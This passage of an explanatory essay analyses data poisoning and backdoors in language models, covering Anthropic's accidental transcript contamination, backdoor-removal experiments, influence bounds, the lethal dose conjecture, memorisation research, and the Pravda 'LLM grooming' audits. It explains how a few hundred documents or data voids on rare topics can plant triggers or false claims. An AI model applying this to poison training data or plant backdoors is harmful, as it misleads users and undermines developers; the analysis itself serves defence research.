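Anthropic also described an accidental case in the system card for its commercial model Claude Opus 4. About 150,000 transcripts from one of the company's safety experiments ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the experiment's fictional scenario. An early version of the model sometimes repeated invented details from the scenario as if they were true, mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive format or raised animal welfare, a theme of the experiment.

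Anthropic responded by training the model on prompts from the experiment, paired with answers based on the behaviour of an earlier model that had not seen the transcripts. This "largely—but not completely" eliminated the problem, even though the company had the advantage of knowing which documents were responsible and which prompts to use. The simulated alignment training in the 250-document experiments had a similar advantage.

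Huang and colleagues tested a defence for developers who know neither the planted behaviour nor its trigger. They planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent, then fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into it, hoping to disrupt the first. This alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original backdoor survived at least in part, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour instead. Training the agent to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. In one example they examined, internal traces of the original trigger remained, but the agent no longer acted on it. The team installed the original backdoors by fine-tuning, so the method may work less well on one learned during pretraining.

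## Why a contributor can be negligible on average and decisive on one question

Most of the poisoned models described so far behaved normally on ordinary prompts and badly on a few particular ones. The attacker's influence was therefore tiny when averaged over what users typically ask, but sometimes nearly total on the prompts the attacker cared about.

### Two measures of influence

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives a certain answer to input $x$, and let $f_0(x)$ be the same probability for a model trained without the contributor's items. The contributor's pointwise influence on $x$ is

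$$\Delta(x)=|f(x)-f_0(x)|,$$

and the worst case is the largest value of $\Delta(x)$ over all inputs. Their averaged influence is

$$A=\sum_x p(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the fraction of typical queries that consist of $x$.

A limit on $A$ implies very little about any single input. If $A$ is at most $a$, then $p(x)\Delta(x)$ is also at most $a$, so $\Delta(x)$ is at most $a/p(x)$. Suppose a contributor supplies 250 of 10 million items and has an averaged influence no greater than their share, 0.000025. For a question that makes up one query in 10 million, the limit on $\Delta(x)$ is 250, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot change by more than 1. If ordinary users never type a backdoor's trigger, $p(x)$ is zero for every input that contains it, so the backdoor adds nothing to $A$ even if it works every time.

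An averaged bound limits how many answers one contributor can control. At most a fraction $a/t$ of queries can have a pointwise influence of $t$ or more, so this contributor could shift the answer by at least 50 percentage points on at most one query in 20,000. That limit is more reassuring for overall quality than for a company or person those queries concern. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day could still give up to 50,000 such answers daily.

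The textbook stability theorem described at the start limits the change in loss on every input, but large neural networks generally don't meet its curvature requirement.

### Counting only the data on the same question

A simple formula shows how a contributor can be negligible by one measure and decisive by the other. Suppose $k$ poisoned items and $n$ clean items bear on one question. The model's answer is a weighted average of what the poisoned items say, what the clean items say and what the model would have answered without either. That last answer is the prior, and it counts for as much as $\lambda$ items. The weight of the poison is then

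$$\frac{k}{k+n+\lambda}.$$

If the poison points to an answer of 1 and everything else points to 0, this weight is also the contributor's pointwise influence.

The table uses $k=250$ and $\lambda=100$. For the last column, the corpus has 10 million clean items, and each subject's share of user questions equals its share of those items.

| Clean items on the question | Weight of the poison | Averaged influence |
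|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.0024% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.0025% |

The size of the corpus affects only the last column. If $N$ is the number of clean items in the whole corpus, the averaged influence is $(n/N)\cdot k/(k+n+\lambda)$, which is always less than $k/N$. So the proportional influence bound holds on average with $C=1$, whichever question the contributor picks. But on a question that no clean item covers, the poison has a weight of 71% whether the corpus contains 10 million items or 10 trillion. The weight depends on the prior and on the contributor's local share, which is their items divided by all the items that bear on that question.

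This conclusion holds only if $\lambda$ stays fixed as the corpus grows. If training penalised departures from the prior in proportion to the size of the corpus, a $\lambda$ of 100 at 10 million items would become 100,000 at 10 billion. The poison's weight would then fall to 0.25% even with no clean data on the question. Anthropic and its partners found that 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size they tested, which makes such scaling unlikely, at least when the model grows with the corpus.

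The formula is a simplified illustration. It has no threshold, so it would give 100 poisoned items with no competition a weight of 50%, whereas 100 documents did almost nothing in those experiments. It treats every question as separate, so it cannot represent the effect of clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger, which made the backdoor stronger in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. It also ignores the order of the data, the learning rate, later training and the difference between preferring an answer and writing it, each of which mattered a great deal in at least one experiment.

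The main prediction, that clean items on the same question dilute the poison, is plausible but largely untested for backdoors.

### Damage averaged over clean text

Halder and colleagues measured the average damage to clean text. Their models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison was conversations in which a trigger preceded either random characters or French. Because they report damage only on text without the trigger, their results would not show even a perfectly reliable backdoor.

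The damage was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training tokens. The smooth theory predicts $a = 2$ because a small amount of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum, the loss increases with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model of this kind can never give a fractional exponent.

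The trained models' fractional exponents were near 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the training length the team set for each model size, larger models had higher exponents.

An exponent of 1 can arise when a model is not quite at the bottom of the valley, because on a slope a small shift changes the height in proportion to the size of the shift. To explain the fractional exponents, the team proposes heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to matter.

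Suppose training limits the effect of any one example to a level $\tau$. A low limit throws away useful information from rare, extreme examples, while a high limit lets each poisoned item push harder. The error from lost information shrinks like $\tau^{-\beta}$ and the error from poison grows like $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. These are balanced when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Each error is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and squaring gives damage proportional to

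$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

With thinner tails, $\beta$ is larger and the exponent is closer to 2. The exponent is fractional because the best limit depends on the amount of poison, so a limit fixed in advance would not produce a fractional exponent.

The team solved one case exactly, a regression with many coordinates in which each example affects only one. Each coordinate is like a separate question, and its estimate is a weighted average of the examples that affect it, much as in the local-share formula. The probability that a clean example is larger than $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means a heavier tail. The attacker makes the poisoned examples more extreme whenever the limit allows it.

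When data is ample, every coordinate receives many clean items and many poisoned ones. The poison shifts each estimate slightly, by about $\varepsilon\tau$, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when the limit $\tau$ is chosen to minimize it.

When data is scarce, each coordinate receives only a few items. Most coordinates get no poison, but a single poisoned item can move a coordinate's estimate by an amount of order $\tau$, because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. The poisoned share of the data therefore determines how many coordinates the poison reaches rather than how far it moves each one. The damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

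For $q=2$, the exponents are 1 and 1/2, so dividing the poisoned share by 100 would divide the damage by 100 with ample data but by only 10 with scarce data. Under the smooth theory, it would divide the damage by 10,000.

Averaged and pointwise influence also diverge most when data is scarce. If each coordinate receives five items on average and one item in 100,000 is poisoned, the poison reaches about one coordinate in 20,000. The average damage is small because so few coordinates are affected, but the estimates for those coordinates can be badly wrong.

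This explanation is less certain for the results in language models. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the limit $\tau$, because training moves parameters slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and longer training lets the poison move them further. They found many such directions in a model with 168 million parameters. They estimate that if the cutoff for flatness is made a thousand times lower, about a tenth of those directions still qualify. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions they have not tested.

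An exponent below 1 would be a problem even for an averaged version of the bound, because damage would shrink more slowly than the share and no constant $C$ would cover every contributor. The smaller models' exponents fell below 1 as training went on. However, the team warns that the pattern may change at very small shares, and an individual contributor's share is usually very small.

### How many inputs are open to attack

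A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data needs to change only one decision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce an attacker who knows which input they want a model to misclassify. The model sorts inputs into two classes, and the attacker can replace up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples. The adversarial risk is the fraction of test inputs on which some permitted replacement would cause an error.

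If one of the rules the learner is considering is perfectly accurate, the lowest achievable adversarial risk is, up to a constant factor,

$$d\cdot\eta.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of a set of rules by the largest number of inputs the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, $d$ is 3, because lines can separate some set of three points in every possible way, but no set of four.

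For simple rules, this is good protection. If the poisoned share is 0.000025 and $d=3$, only about 0.0075% of inputs are vulnerable, ignoring the constant. Hanneke and colleagues' learning algorithm can also certify, for nearly all the other inputs, that no permitted replacement would change its answer.

The result resembles the proportional influence bound with $C$ set by complexity, but it limits the number of vulnerable inputs rather than the influence on each. On a vulnerable input, the attacker succeeds completely. The guarantee is still stronger than a limit on averaged influence, because it holds even if the attacker chooses different poison for every input. The stability that Bousquet and Elisseeff studied is weaker. It concerns whether the answer to a typical input would change if one example, chosen without regard to that input, were replaced with a random one.

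The guarantee weakens when no rule is perfectly accurate. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for any learner that does not use randomness, there are problems in which an attacker can raise the learner's error to at least twice that of the best available rule. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies the role of randomness in this harder setting.

For a fixed number of poisoned examples, $\eta$ shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem is still compatible with the finding that 250 documents were enough at every size, partly because the risk covers only test inputs of the kind that occur in clean data, which excludes inputs containing a rare trigger.

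$d$ also increases with model size, and for neural networks it usually grows at least as fast as the number of parameters. Suppose $d$ equals the number of parameters and a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter. The 420,000 poisoned tokens in those 250 documents then give a $d\eta$ of 21,000 at every model size. Since a risk cannot exceed 1, the theorem offers no protection. This calculation is crude, because tokens are not independent examples in a two-class problem, but it suggests that greater complexity can cancel the benefit of a larger corpus.

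### The lethal dose conjecture

Complexity describes a whole set of rules, but some questions are harder to learn than others. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) therefore consider each input separately in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs $m$ clean examples to answer an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/m$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. Their attacker knows what clean data looks like and can add and remove examples.

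The argument compares two possible worlds in which the question has different correct answers. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of examples that would have to change to make data from one world look like data from the other. If $\delta$ is small, most examples are equally likely in both worlds, so a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make the worlds indistinguishable by changing about $\delta N$ examples, which is $N/m$ if $m$ is about $1/\delta$.

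Wang and colleagues prove both steps for any two such worlds and the full conjecture for several types of problem. In one type, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner has to memorise the answer to each.

For a fixed question and a fixed kind of data, poison succeeds when its share of the data reaches about $1/m$, so ten times as much data can tolerate ten times as much poison. This is consistent with the near-constant dose found in the poisoning experiments, because the extra data there was mostly irrelevant to the planted behaviour.

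The memorisation problem shows why relevance matters. If there are $M$ equally common inputs, a learner needs on the order of $M$ examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. The tolerable dose is then about $N/M$, the number of clean examples of that input.

The conjecture seems to imply that the lethal dose stays constant if the corpus grows but the number of relevant clean documents does not, though Wang and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves. Suppose 50 of 10 million documents cover a topic. A learner has to read about 200,000 documents to find one of them, so $N/m$ is 50. If the corpus grows to 10 billion documents and still only 50 cover the topic, $m$ rises to 200 million and $N/m$ is still 50. If coverage had grown with the corpus, the tolerable dose would have risen to 50,000.

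The local-share formula gives a similar result, because the poison outweighs the clean data once $k$ exceeds $n$. But the conjecture concerns the most poison that any defence could withstand, not the number of documents an ordinary model needs to learn a planted behaviour. A trigger that appears in no clean document has a tolerable dose of essentially zero, yet planting the gibberish backdoor took more than 100 documents.

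If the conjecture is right, an existing defence called Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned item can corrupt only one vote, so with $N/m$ parts the attacker needs on the order of $N/m$ poisoned items.

Wang and colleagues helped the component models learn from fewer examples, which doubled the guaranteed tolerance on one image dataset and tripled it on another. This works because the developer can train more models. In a single ordinary model, learning from fewer examples may also make poisoning more effective.

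This defence would fail on rare topics. If a developer divides 50 relevant documents among 1,000 parts of the training data, at least 950 of the models are trained without any of them.

### When a limited capacity makes share matter

According to the local-share formula, enough repetition should teach a model anything that the rest of its data does not contradict. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that this prediction can fail. They mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. The study did not involve poisoning, but the biographies resembled poison in that the rest of the training data probably contained little about these people.

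The share of biographies in the training data strongly affected how much a model recalled from them. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% but 80% of the details at 40%.

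Repetition did not make up for a low share. When biographies were 20% of the data, recall was still near zero after the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger model about 200 times. With $\lambda=100$ and no competing data, the local-share formula would have given the biographies a weight of 97% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity. A model that cannot store everything gets the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most for the space used. Halving the share of biographies halves the benefit of remembering one, and below a critical share, using the space for web text reduces the loss more. A larger model has more space, so its critical share is lower.

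The smaller model's training time fits this account. When biographies made up more than 40% of the data, the number of training steps needed to reach a given level of recall was inversely proportional to their share, so a constant number of exposures was enough, as in the poisoning experiments. At lower shares, the number of steps grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

These results may be compatible with a near-constant poison dose because a backdoor takes much less space to store than the biographies do. The 250 poisoned documents repeated one association, whereas the 320,000 biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts. At a 20% share, each biography made up about 0.00006% of the training data. All 250 poisoned documents together made up 0.00016% of the largest model's data, and that model had nearly 200 times as many parameters as the smaller model trained on the biographies.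 The backdoor could have been above the critical share at every model size tested.

One remedy that Gu and colleagues tried supports this explanation. When they kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, the models memorised significantly more of them. Someone with only one claim to plant can already concentrate all their samples on it.

However, they found similar thresholds when they taught models to calculate the slope between two points, which is one skill rather than a long list of facts. Whether share matters may therefore not depend only on how much information the model has to store.

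If capacity is the explanation, adding enough clean data to a model of fixed size should eventually stop 250 poisoned documents from working, even if none of the clean data is relevant. The pretraining experiments cannot rule this out, because they varied the clean data only fourfold at a given model size. In practice, adding clean data would probably offer little protection, because developers usually enlarge the model along with the corpus, which also lowers the critical share.

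## Why learning rare facts requires some examples to have large influence

A model needs large pointwise influence to learn anything that only a few documents mention. That influence also makes the model easy to poison, but a developer who trained it away would also stop the model from learning rare facts. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved a version of this for data with many rare subgroups. On such data, a learner that doesn't fit examples it has seen only once is less accurate.

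### The argument from rare subgroups

Feldman considers learners that assign labels to inputs, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Each label covers many subgroups (one species of bird seen from one angle, say), and the learner isn't given their frequencies. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. Learning the label of such a subgroup helps if the subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of all inputs, because it will probably come up again, but is of little use if the subgroup is an oddity that will almost never recur. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it does best by fitting both.

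Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right mainly because that example was in the training data. For a learning algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the amount of memorisation is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained model and $S\setminus i$ is the dataset without example $i$. If models trained with the example label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 15% of the time, its memorisation is 0.8. Memorisation is essentially the example's pointwise influence on its own input.

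When the labels contain no mistakes, Feldman's theorem implies

$$\text{err}(A)\ \ge\ \text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot E[u].$$

In words, a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error, $\text{opt}$, plus a cost $\tau_1$ for each once-seen example that the trained model still gets wrong. The number of those examples is $u$. The cost is

$$\tau_1=\frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

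where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance of seeing a subgroup exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average true frequency of the subgroups that appear once.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A model that got all 8,500 of these subgroups wrong would have 8 percentage points more error. With ten equally common labels, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the added error to about 7 points.

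Even the best learner has an error of about 15% here, because some subgroups never appear in the data. The chance that a new example comes from an unseen subgroup is roughly the fraction of training examples that are the only one from their subgroup, an estimate due to Alan Turing. That fraction is 17% here, and a learner guessing about unseen subgroups is wrong nine times in ten, which gives the 15%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same estimate to derive a minimum error rate for language models on arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data. So a model will get some rare facts wrong however readily it memorises, and it will get more wrong if it doesn't memorise.

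The increase in error from ignoring examples seen only once depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman also shows that this increase is close to zero if almost no subgroups have frequencies near $1/n$.

The theorem extends to data with some wrong labels. The learner should fit the label on a once-seen example as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, so the best learner also memorises some mistakes. This is a problem for defences against poisoning, because a false claim on a topic that no other example covers gives the learner the same evidence as a rare fact.

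### Thousands of models trained on subsets

Measuring memorisation directly from its definition would mean retraining without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each on a random 70% of the images. Roughly 1,400 models had trained on any given image and 600 had not, so the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates how far the models memorised it. Comparing the same two groups on a test image estimates how much the training image influenced the models' accuracy on that test image. They also trained 4,000 models on each of two smaller datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes).

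About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The gap is small, probably in part because some of the memorised images are mislabelled, and removing those improves accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang used influence estimates to look for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

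| Dataset | Test images strongly influenced | Share of test set | Influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. Very few test images were affected on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has plenty of examples.

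When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the affected test images. Those test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed training images had been useful for little else. The large drop on the test images themselves is less informative, because the researchers had picked them for being sensitive to the removal. One weakness is that the highest influences came mostly from near-duplicates, such as photographs taken together, which are an accident of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the influences were below that level, and the training and test images in those pairs generally looked alike without being copies.

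*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks, including judging whether a text is positive or negative. Again, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy markedly more than removing random ones.

### What language models retain from a few documents

These models were all classifiers. For language models, the best controlled evidence comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). *Hubble* trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times each. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single insertion raised accuracy on the inserted questions from three of the tests. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing personal detail almost perfectly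 if the prompt supplied the rest, but it did much worse when given only the name.

Share of the training data mattered more here than in the poisoning experiments. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on five times as much text. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Two corpus sizes are enough to show dilution, but they are weak evidence that it is proportional.

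This seems to conflict with the result for the gibberish backdoor, which extra clean text hardly delayed. Forgetting may explain the difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them, and a larger corpus leaves longer gaps between copies. Limited capacity, which Gu and colleagues blamed for their model's poor recall of biographies, may also play a part, since the model had many different texts to store. If this is right, adding training text without enlarging the model could make it forget rare truths sooner than it forgets a backdoor.

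Natural data shows the same dependence on frequency, with plenty of exceptions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(a\log_{10}P+b\log_{10}S+c),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation. The number of works is only a stand-in for what the models trained on, and the study is correlational. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts between checkpoints, found that models learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times in a stretch of training, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared over 1,000 times. Rare facts are hard for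 a language model to learn, then, but it does learn some of them from a handful of documents.

### How many documents a bounded model would need

Suppose a developer could guarantee that adding one document never changes the probability of any answer by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $f_0$ be the probability of an answer before anyone adds documents about a fact, and $f_j$ the probability after $j$ of them. Then

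$$|f_m-f_0|\le\sum_{j=1}^{m}|f_j-f_{j-1}|\le m\varepsilon.$$

So $m$ documents can change the probability by at most $m\varepsilon$. Now take the proportional influence bound with $C=1{,}000$, which gives each document up to a thousand times the influence it would have in a simple mean. In a corpus of $N$ = one billion documents, $\varepsilon$ is $1{,}000/N$, or one in a million. To raise the right answer from near 0 to 90%, the model needs at least

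$$m=\frac{0.9}{\varepsilon}=900{,}000$$

documents that state the fact. In a corpus of ten billion, it would need nine million. If each document bore on one fact, a billion documents could teach the model only about 1,100 facts that it could not otherwise guess. At 100 facts per document, the limit would be about 110,000.

A larger constant doesn't solve the problem. For the model to learn a fact from ten documents, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.09, so $C$ must be at least 90 million. The bound then also allows ten poisoned documents to raise the probability of a false claim to 90%. A bound that treats all inputs and documents alike has to allow both or neither. A limit on averaged influence avoids this conflict, but only because it gives little protection on rare questions.

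Feldman proves that if changing one example can shift the model's prediction on any input by at most $\gamma$, no example's memorisation can exceed $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at one in a million, the learner effectively memorises nothing, so on every rare subgroup whose label it cannot infer, it incurs the full error that memorisation would have avoided.

No developer has trained a language model under so strict a bound. The closest method is differentially private training, which usually caps each example's contribution to every update and adds random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained this way. The model scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, its closest ordinary counterpart. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so private training may not explain the whole gap.

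VaultGemma's formal guarantee was far looser than the bound above. Under the guarantee, one sequence of 1,024 tokens could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, apart from a negligible extra term. Seven sequences could therefore multiply it by more than a million, enough to raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to 90%. The guarantee would not rule out an attack with 250 documents, yet the model lost much of its factual knowledge.

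In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without added noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. Under the stricter privacy settings it learned none, even at 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. The loosest of those settings still allowed one example to multiply a probability by about 440,000, so the noise, not the guarantee, prevented the model from learning from 60 examples. A better training method might therefore recover some of the lost facts under the same guarantee, but no training method can exceed the limit set by the proportional bound.

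A model that fails to learn a fact usually still answers questions about it. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models often respond to questions on rare topics with fluent but made-up answers. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more candidate words, which may make this more likely.

### Whether models could memorise less

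One reply is that much memorisation is unnecessary. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a way to confine what a model memorises about particular repeated sequences to a set of neurons. After the researchers removed those neurons, the model predicted new text as well as an ordinary model did. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports increasing and decreasing memorisation without changing results on unseen examples. Memorising can even do harm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, describes cases in which a model fits its training data by memorising examples instead of learning the underlying rule.

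These results are encouraging for privacy and copyright, where the concern is that a model will reproduce its training text. They are weaker evidence about rare facts, because performance on unseen text is an average, and a model could lose thousands of obscure facts without changing that average much.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a better reply. In its experiments on artificial languages, more training data improved learning and reduced memorisation in Feldman's sense, because the rest of the data made each string easier to predict. The same should hold for anything with a pattern, such as grammar or the plural of an unfamiliar noun, but extra data can't help with an obscure person's birthplace if nothing else in the corpus implies it. Fewer examples therefore need large influence, but some still do.

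### Moving rare facts into a database

A developer could instead keep rare facts out of the model. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to query a database with an entity and a relation. The retrieved values do not count towards the pretraining loss, so training does little to make the model memorise them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the database's fixed format with a searchable index of factual passages, and trains the model to decide when and how to search it. Limited capacity is another reason to keep facts out of the model. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that models store only about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

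If the facts are stored in a database that the model searches, a developer could in principle bound each document's influence on the parameters while losing much less knowledge. But if the database has one entry on a subject and the model repeats whatever it finds, the person who wrote that entry has a pointwise influence close to 1 on the system's answers about that subject. Retrieval moves the large influence to the database, where the developer can see which entry produced an answer and delete it without retraining. That is an improvement, and probably the strongest of the replies, but the system as a whole still violates the bound.

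### Limiting influence on values but not on facts

The last proposal is to apply the bound only to contested values, such as how a model should weigh privacy against safety, and to exempt facts. The bound interferes much less with learning values, because the number of people with a view on a contested question grows with the number of contributors, while a fact may appear in ten documents however large the corpus grows. If a million people each have at most a millionth of the influence, 600,000 who agree can still move the answer by 60 percentage points, so the model can learn what most people think without any one person having a large influence.

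VaultGemma's results loosely fit this. On SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, it scored 46.2%, compared with 49.3% for Gemma 3 1B. Chance is about 33%, so the private model lost roughly a fifth of the margin above chance, compared with over 70% of the TriviaQA score. Common sense, like values, rests on patterns that many documents share, though the two are not the same.

Facts and value judgements are hard to tell apart in training data. The limited memory models come closest to doing this, and they separate out facts that fit a simple form, such as a person and a birthplace. Value judgements have no such form, and many sentences contain both a fact and a value judgement. For example, the claim that one company's products are safer than another's is both factual and a recommendation.

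Separating by stage of training is more practical, since a developer could limit each rater's influence on the preference data without limiting the influence of pretraining documents. But what models learn in the two stages overlaps. The ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* shifted a model towards false claims, and Tice and colleagues added documents to pretraining that changed how readily models chose harmful actions.

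Even a perfect separation would leave a way round, because judgements depend on facts. Suppose a model's support for a policy is

$$v=a+wq,$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to some claim about the policy's effects, $w$ is how much that claim matters, and $a$ reflects everything else, including values. A bound on values limits changes to $a$. Someone who plants the claim and raises $q$ by 0.9 moves the verdict by $0.9w$, or 45 percentage points if $w$ is a half. The proposal would therefore do more to restrain people who can only report preferences than people who can also publish documents.

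Some values, like some facts, are rare in training data. Very few documents may describe what a small religious community considers respectful, for example, and Feldman's analysis implies that limits on memorisation harm such groups most. In one of Feldman's examples with two groups, capping memorisation at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the group with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points for the group with 10,000. A developer could treat the community's view as a fact about its members, which the model may learn freely, and apply the limits only to the model's own verdicts. The developer would then have to decide which questions call for a verdict and which call for a description of what people believe, and that decision is contested.

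## Topics on which a few sources decide what a model says

A model that learns rare facts from a handful of documents can learn falsehoods the same way. How much this matters depends on how many subjects have so few sources and on who writes them. Search engine researchers encountered this problem before chatbots became popular.

### From search engines to chatbots

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) give the example of "underwater basket weaving", which has far fewer searches and far fewer results than "basketball". Such voids arise on their own, and Golebiewski and boyd think most can be harmless at first, though they are often hard to detect.

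Manipulators can also create a void by inventing a term. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who built a collection of material around new terms instead of steering searchers to a single website. Since nobody else uses the term, everything a searcher finds about it comes from the manipulators. A void closes when reliable sources publish on the same subject, but they seldom have a reason to write about something that never happened.

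A void can affect a chatbot by two routes. One is retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question and bases its answer on a few of the pages it finds. The local share that matters is then a share of those few pages, so one page may be enough if it ranks well. The effect can begin as soon as a search engine lists the page, and it ends when the page disappears from the results.

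Text can influence a model through training only if it gets into the developer's dataset and appears often enough for the model to learn from it. The effect may not appear until the developer releases a new model, but it can then outlast the web pages that caused it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about data voids and chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concluded that the network was really publishing for AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

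NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers, refuted it in just under half, and gave no real answer in the rest.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different figure. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions in Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city.

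| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits' results are much closer on links than on false claims. Part of the gap in false claims must come from the prompts, because a third of NewsGuard's tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, and Alyukov and colleagues used no such prompts. NewsGuard's report doesn't break the results down by type of prompt, so the 33.6% can't be taken as the risk to someone who asks in good faith.

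The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

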